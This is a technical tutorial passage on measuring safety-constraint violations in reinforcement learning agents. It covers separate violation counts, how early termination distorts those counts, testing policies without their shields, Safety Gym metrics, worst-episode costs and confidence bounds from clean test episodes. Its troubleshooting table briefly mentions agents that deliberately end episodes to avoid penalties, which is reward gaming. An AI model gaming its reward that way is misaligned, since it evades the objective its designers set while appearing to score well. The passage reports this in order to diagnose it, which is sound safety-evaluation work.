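An agent's reward doesn't show whether the agent respects a constraint. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a gridworld test in which an agent without a shield reached a reasonable reward but broke the safety rule throughout training. Even a reward that includes a penalty for violations doesn't reliably show them, so the designer has to count violations separately, during training and when testing the final policy.

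### Recording each episode

This function tests a policy and stores three numbers per episode. It reads the `task_reward` entry that the earlier penalty wrapper saved in `info`, so the return excludes the penalty.

```python
def evaluate(env, policy, episodes):
    results = []
    for i in range(episodes):
        obs, info = env.reset(seed=1000 + i)
        task_return, violations, steps, done = 0.0, 0, 0, False
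        while not done:
            obs, reward, terminated, truncated, info = env.step(policy(obs))
            task_return += info.get("task_reward", reward)
            violations += int(info.get("violation", False))
            steps += 1
            done = terminated or truncated
        results.append((task_return, violations, steps))
    return results
```

For the delivery robot's direct route, the function records a return of 7 and one violation, regardless of the penalty. The fixed seeds give every agent the same set of layouts. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) also uses this method.

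The code that detects violations needs its own test. In *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions*, Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026) trained agents not to kill harmless creatures in the survival game Craftax. They checked that their detector counted no kills for a policy that never attacked and many for one that always did. They also avoided using the game's achievement flags, which switch on at the first kill of each kind of creature and then stay on, so killing ten cows in an episode would have counted the same as killing one.

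A detector can easily miss violations, as the driving simulator MetaDrive shows. Its *Reward, Cost, Termination, and Step Information* lists a cost of 1 for hitting a person, but the cost function it prints for the basic environment checks only for leaving the road and for hitting vehicles or objects. The function also returns at most one cost per step, so a car that leaves the road and hits another vehicle in the same step gets a cost of only 1. The documentation suggests recording which kind of object caused each cost, which would make both problems easier to notice.

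Training logs can't replace a test of the final policy, because they mix results from many versions of the policy and include exploratory actions. In one of Tetteh and Fleming's runs, a simulated four-legged robot had a return of 2,715 partway through training. When they tested the final policy without random exploration, its return was −628.

### How early termination distorts the counts

An agent that violates the constraint once every 100 steps commits 10 violations in a 1,000-step episode. If the episode ends at the first violation, the same agent commits only 1, so a designer who allows 5 per episode would wrongly accept it.

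The cost rate, or average cost per step, corrects for episodes shortened by termination. A cost of 10 over 1,000 steps and a cost of 1 over 100 steps both give a rate of 0.01. But the correction works only if the agent would have kept violating the constraint at the same rate after the first violation. An agent that enters a forbidden area on step 100 and would have stayed there has the same cost rate if the episode ends at that step, although it is far more dangerous.

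| Agent | Violations per episode, with termination | Violations per episode, without | Cost rate, with termination | Cost rate, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violates once every 100 steps | 1 | 10 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Enters on step 100 and stays | 1 | 901 | 0.01 | 0.901 |

The designer should run one test in which only the time limit ends an episode. Singh and colleagues score every agent this way, regardless of how it was trained. Their test environment counts violations but doesn't penalize them or end episodes because of them.

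In MetaDrive, separate settings control whether hitting a vehicle, an object or a person ends the episode. The printed code has no such setting for leaving the road, which always ends the episode. So at most one road departure can be counted per episode, even with the other settings off.

An agent trained with termination may behave erratically in this test, so it helps to record the step of the first violation as well as the total number of violations. If the first violation would destroy a real robot, the step at which it occurs is more useful than the total.

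### Removing the mask or shield

A second test runs the policy in a simulator without its mask or shield. *CarryOn* (2026) tests a robot policy that had already learned from 19,664 safe demonstrations, both with and without a shield. Violations occurred in 52.6% of test episodes without the shield and 6.1% with it. The lower figure describes the policy and shield together, so it would no longer apply if the shield failed. The share of episodes in which the robot completed its task without a violation was almost the same, at 25.3% without the shield and 25.6% with it, so the shield rarely turned prevented violations into successes.

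A high violation rate in this test isn't necessarily a defect. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) uses the same safety filter in training and deployment so that the policy learns to avoid unnecessary corrections. The filter is therefore part of the finished system, like Zabounidis and colleagues' mask.

The designer can also count how often the shield changes an action. Suppose it does so on 1% of steps, or 10 times in a 1,000-step episode. If the shield fails in one of every 1,000 such cases, the agent will commit about one violation per 100 episodes. Penalising interventions during training, as *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) does, should make them rarer.

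### Safety Gym's three measures

Ray and colleagues track three numbers for each training run in Safety Gym: the average return per episode, the average total cost per episode, and the cost rate over all of training.

The cost rate has a simple relationship to the limit d. The average episode during training met the limit if

cost rate × average episode length ≤ d

With 1,000-step episodes and a limit of 25, the cost rate must be at most 0.025.

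Ray and colleagues rank every agent that breaks the cost limit below every agent that meets it. With a limit of 25, an agent with a return of 20 and a cost of 26 ranks below one that stands still, with a return and cost of 0. This follows from the definition of a constraint, but it makes the ranking sensitive to measurement error near the limit. Between two agents that meet the limit after equally long training, one is better if it has a higher return without a higher cost rate, or a lower cost rate without a lower return. If one agent has both a higher return and a higher cost rate, the rule doesn't rank them.

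Ray and colleagues acknowledge two weaknesses of the cost rate. One is that a long run can average out a high cost rate early in training. For example, an agent with a cost rate of 0.05 for its first million steps and 0.01 for the next nine million has an overall rate of 0.014, although it committed 50,000 violations in the first million steps.

The second weakness is that the cost rate doesn't show how much the cost varies between episodes. An agent with a cost of 25 in every episode has the same cost rate as one that alternates between 0 and 50. Tomilin and colleagues instead average the excess over the limit throughout training, counting it as zero whenever the agent is within the limit, and divide by the limit. With a limit of 25, the steady agent scores 0 and the alternating one scores 0.5.

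### Violations that averages hide

The average cost can be low even when a few episodes are very bad, so Tetteh and Fleming also report the average cost of the worst 10% of episodes. If 90 of 100 episodes have no cost and the other 10 each have a cost of 100, the overall average is 10, but the average for the worst 10% is 100.

They found large gaps between the average cost and the cost in the worst episodes. On a task where a simple robot pushes a box, one method's cost averaged 20 over all episodes but 204 over the worst 10%. When they tested five standard constrained algorithms on three navigation tasks, the worst 10% of episodes averaged between 4.4 and 18.2 times the limit. Tightening the constraints didn't help on the tasks they tried, because the return collapsed before the worst episodes came within the limit. But on simulated running tasks, several methods kept even the worst episodes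 within the limit and still earned a high return.

The share of episodes with any violation, or with more violations than the designer allows, is also useful. Singh and colleagues compared three Craftax agents with similar returns. One was trained with a limit on kills in each episode, one with a limit on the average number of kills per episode, and one with a fixed penalty.

| Training method | Average return | Episodes with more than one kill | Average kills in the worst 10% |
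|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on each episode | 34.2 | 0.4% | 1.04 |
| Limit on the average | 34.3 | 1.3% | 1.14 |
| Fixed penalty | 35.3 | 13.8% | 2.20 |

The fixed-penalty agent also killed nearly twice as often per step as the other two, so its bad episodes partly reflect a higher average. The other two killed at almost the same rate, so comparing them is fairer, but the difference in their bad episodes is small. That difference was much larger in a second task, where each unit of wood beyond the first eight was a violation. The agent with a per-episode limit committed more than one violation in 10% of episodes, compared with 55% for the agent with a limit on the average. But one training run on that task collapsed, so the exact figures are less reliable.

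### How many clean episodes are enough

A test with no violations doesn't prove that the violation rate is zero. If each episode independently has a probability p of containing a violation, the chance of n clean episodes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

If a trained agent never violates the constraint in 300 independent test episodes, the 95% upper confidence bound on its violation rate is 0.99% of episodes. If the true rate were higher than that, a 300-episode test would show no violations less than 5% of the time. For large n, the bound after n episodes without a violation is close to 3/n.

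| Episodes, all clean | 95% upper bound on the share with a violation |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 128 | 2.3% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Published tests are often too small to support strong claims about rare violations. *Safe Continuous-time Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph Form* (2026) uses 100 episodes by default, and Tomilin and colleagues use 128. The delivery robot, which slips on 2% of its trips down the narrow aisle, would have a 13% chance of passing a 100-trip test without a violation.

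If one violation occurs, the designer needs about 475 episodes in total to support the same 1% bound. Discarding the failed test and repeating it until 300 episodes run without a violation would invalidate the calculation.

Checking a limit above zero can take more data than checking a limit of zero. Suppose the robot may average 0.01 violations per trip, which is 3 in 300 trips. A robot that always uses the aisle averages 6 violations in 300 trips, but it has about a 15% chance of committing 3 or fewer and appearing to comply.

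The calculation also assumes that the test episodes are independent and resemble the conditions in which the agent will be used. If the policy, the layout and the environment involve no randomness, all 300 episodes will be identical.

Even a sound test covers only the tested policy. Retraining with the same method but a different random seed can produce a less safe policy. Tetteh and Fleming call a method safe on a task only if every training run passes. On a two-legged walking task, their own method kept the worst 10% of episodes within the limit of 25 in four training runs, but those episodes averaged 28.3 in the fifth.

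### From symptom to cause

The table lists likely causes of five common problems and a first test for each.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes get shorter while the return rises | The agent ends episodes deliberately to avoid negative rewards, or it has learned to finish the task faster | Count how many episodes end in success and how many in a violation |
| The agent stands still | The penalty outweighed the reward early in training, before the agent learned the task | Compare its task return with that of a policy that does nothing, then retrain with a smaller initial penalty |
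| Violations persist under a large penalty | The penalty doesn't reach the learner, or the agent can't avoid or recover from violations | Run the two-state test, then train with the penalty and no task reward |
| Good results vanish without the mask | The agent relied on the mask and never learned which actions to avoid | Count how often the unmasked policy chooses a disallowed action |
| Cost hovers around the limit | The multiplier is oscillating, or the agent is using its full allowance | Plot the cost and the multiplier together, and measure the size of each excess |

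*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) exposes idle agents by counting the episodes in which the agent reaches its goal without a violation. Wagner and colleagues count the return as zero in episodes with a violation, which can mislead when returns are negative. If a safe delivery returns −3, an agent that violates the constraint in every episode scores 0 and looks better than one that always delivers safely.

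Looking at clean episodes separately also helps. On one of Tetteh and Fleming's navigation tasks, the clean episodes had almost no return, so the agent was safe only when it accomplished little. An agent that accomplishes little may still be unsafe. Another method on the same task averaged a return of about zero and a cost of 51, twice the limit.

If the trained agent still violates the constraint, early termination may be the cause. Chane-Sane and colleagues note that ending an episode at a violation gives the agent no practice at recovering. Letting some training episodes continue after a violation tests this explanation.

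A cost near the limit is normal for a method that limits the average, because using the full allowance usually brings more reward. Belouadah and colleagues measure how often the average cost exceeds the limit after the first 30% of training. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) also measures the average excess in the episodes that break the limit. Applied to batches of episodes, the two measures distinguish a small fluctuation from a large oscillation. Costs that alternate between 24 and 26 exceed a limit of 25 by 1 half the time, while costs that alternate between 0 and 50 exceed it equally often, but by 25. For the small fluctuation, the designer can train with a limit slightly lower than the real one, while the large oscillation requires damping the multiplier.
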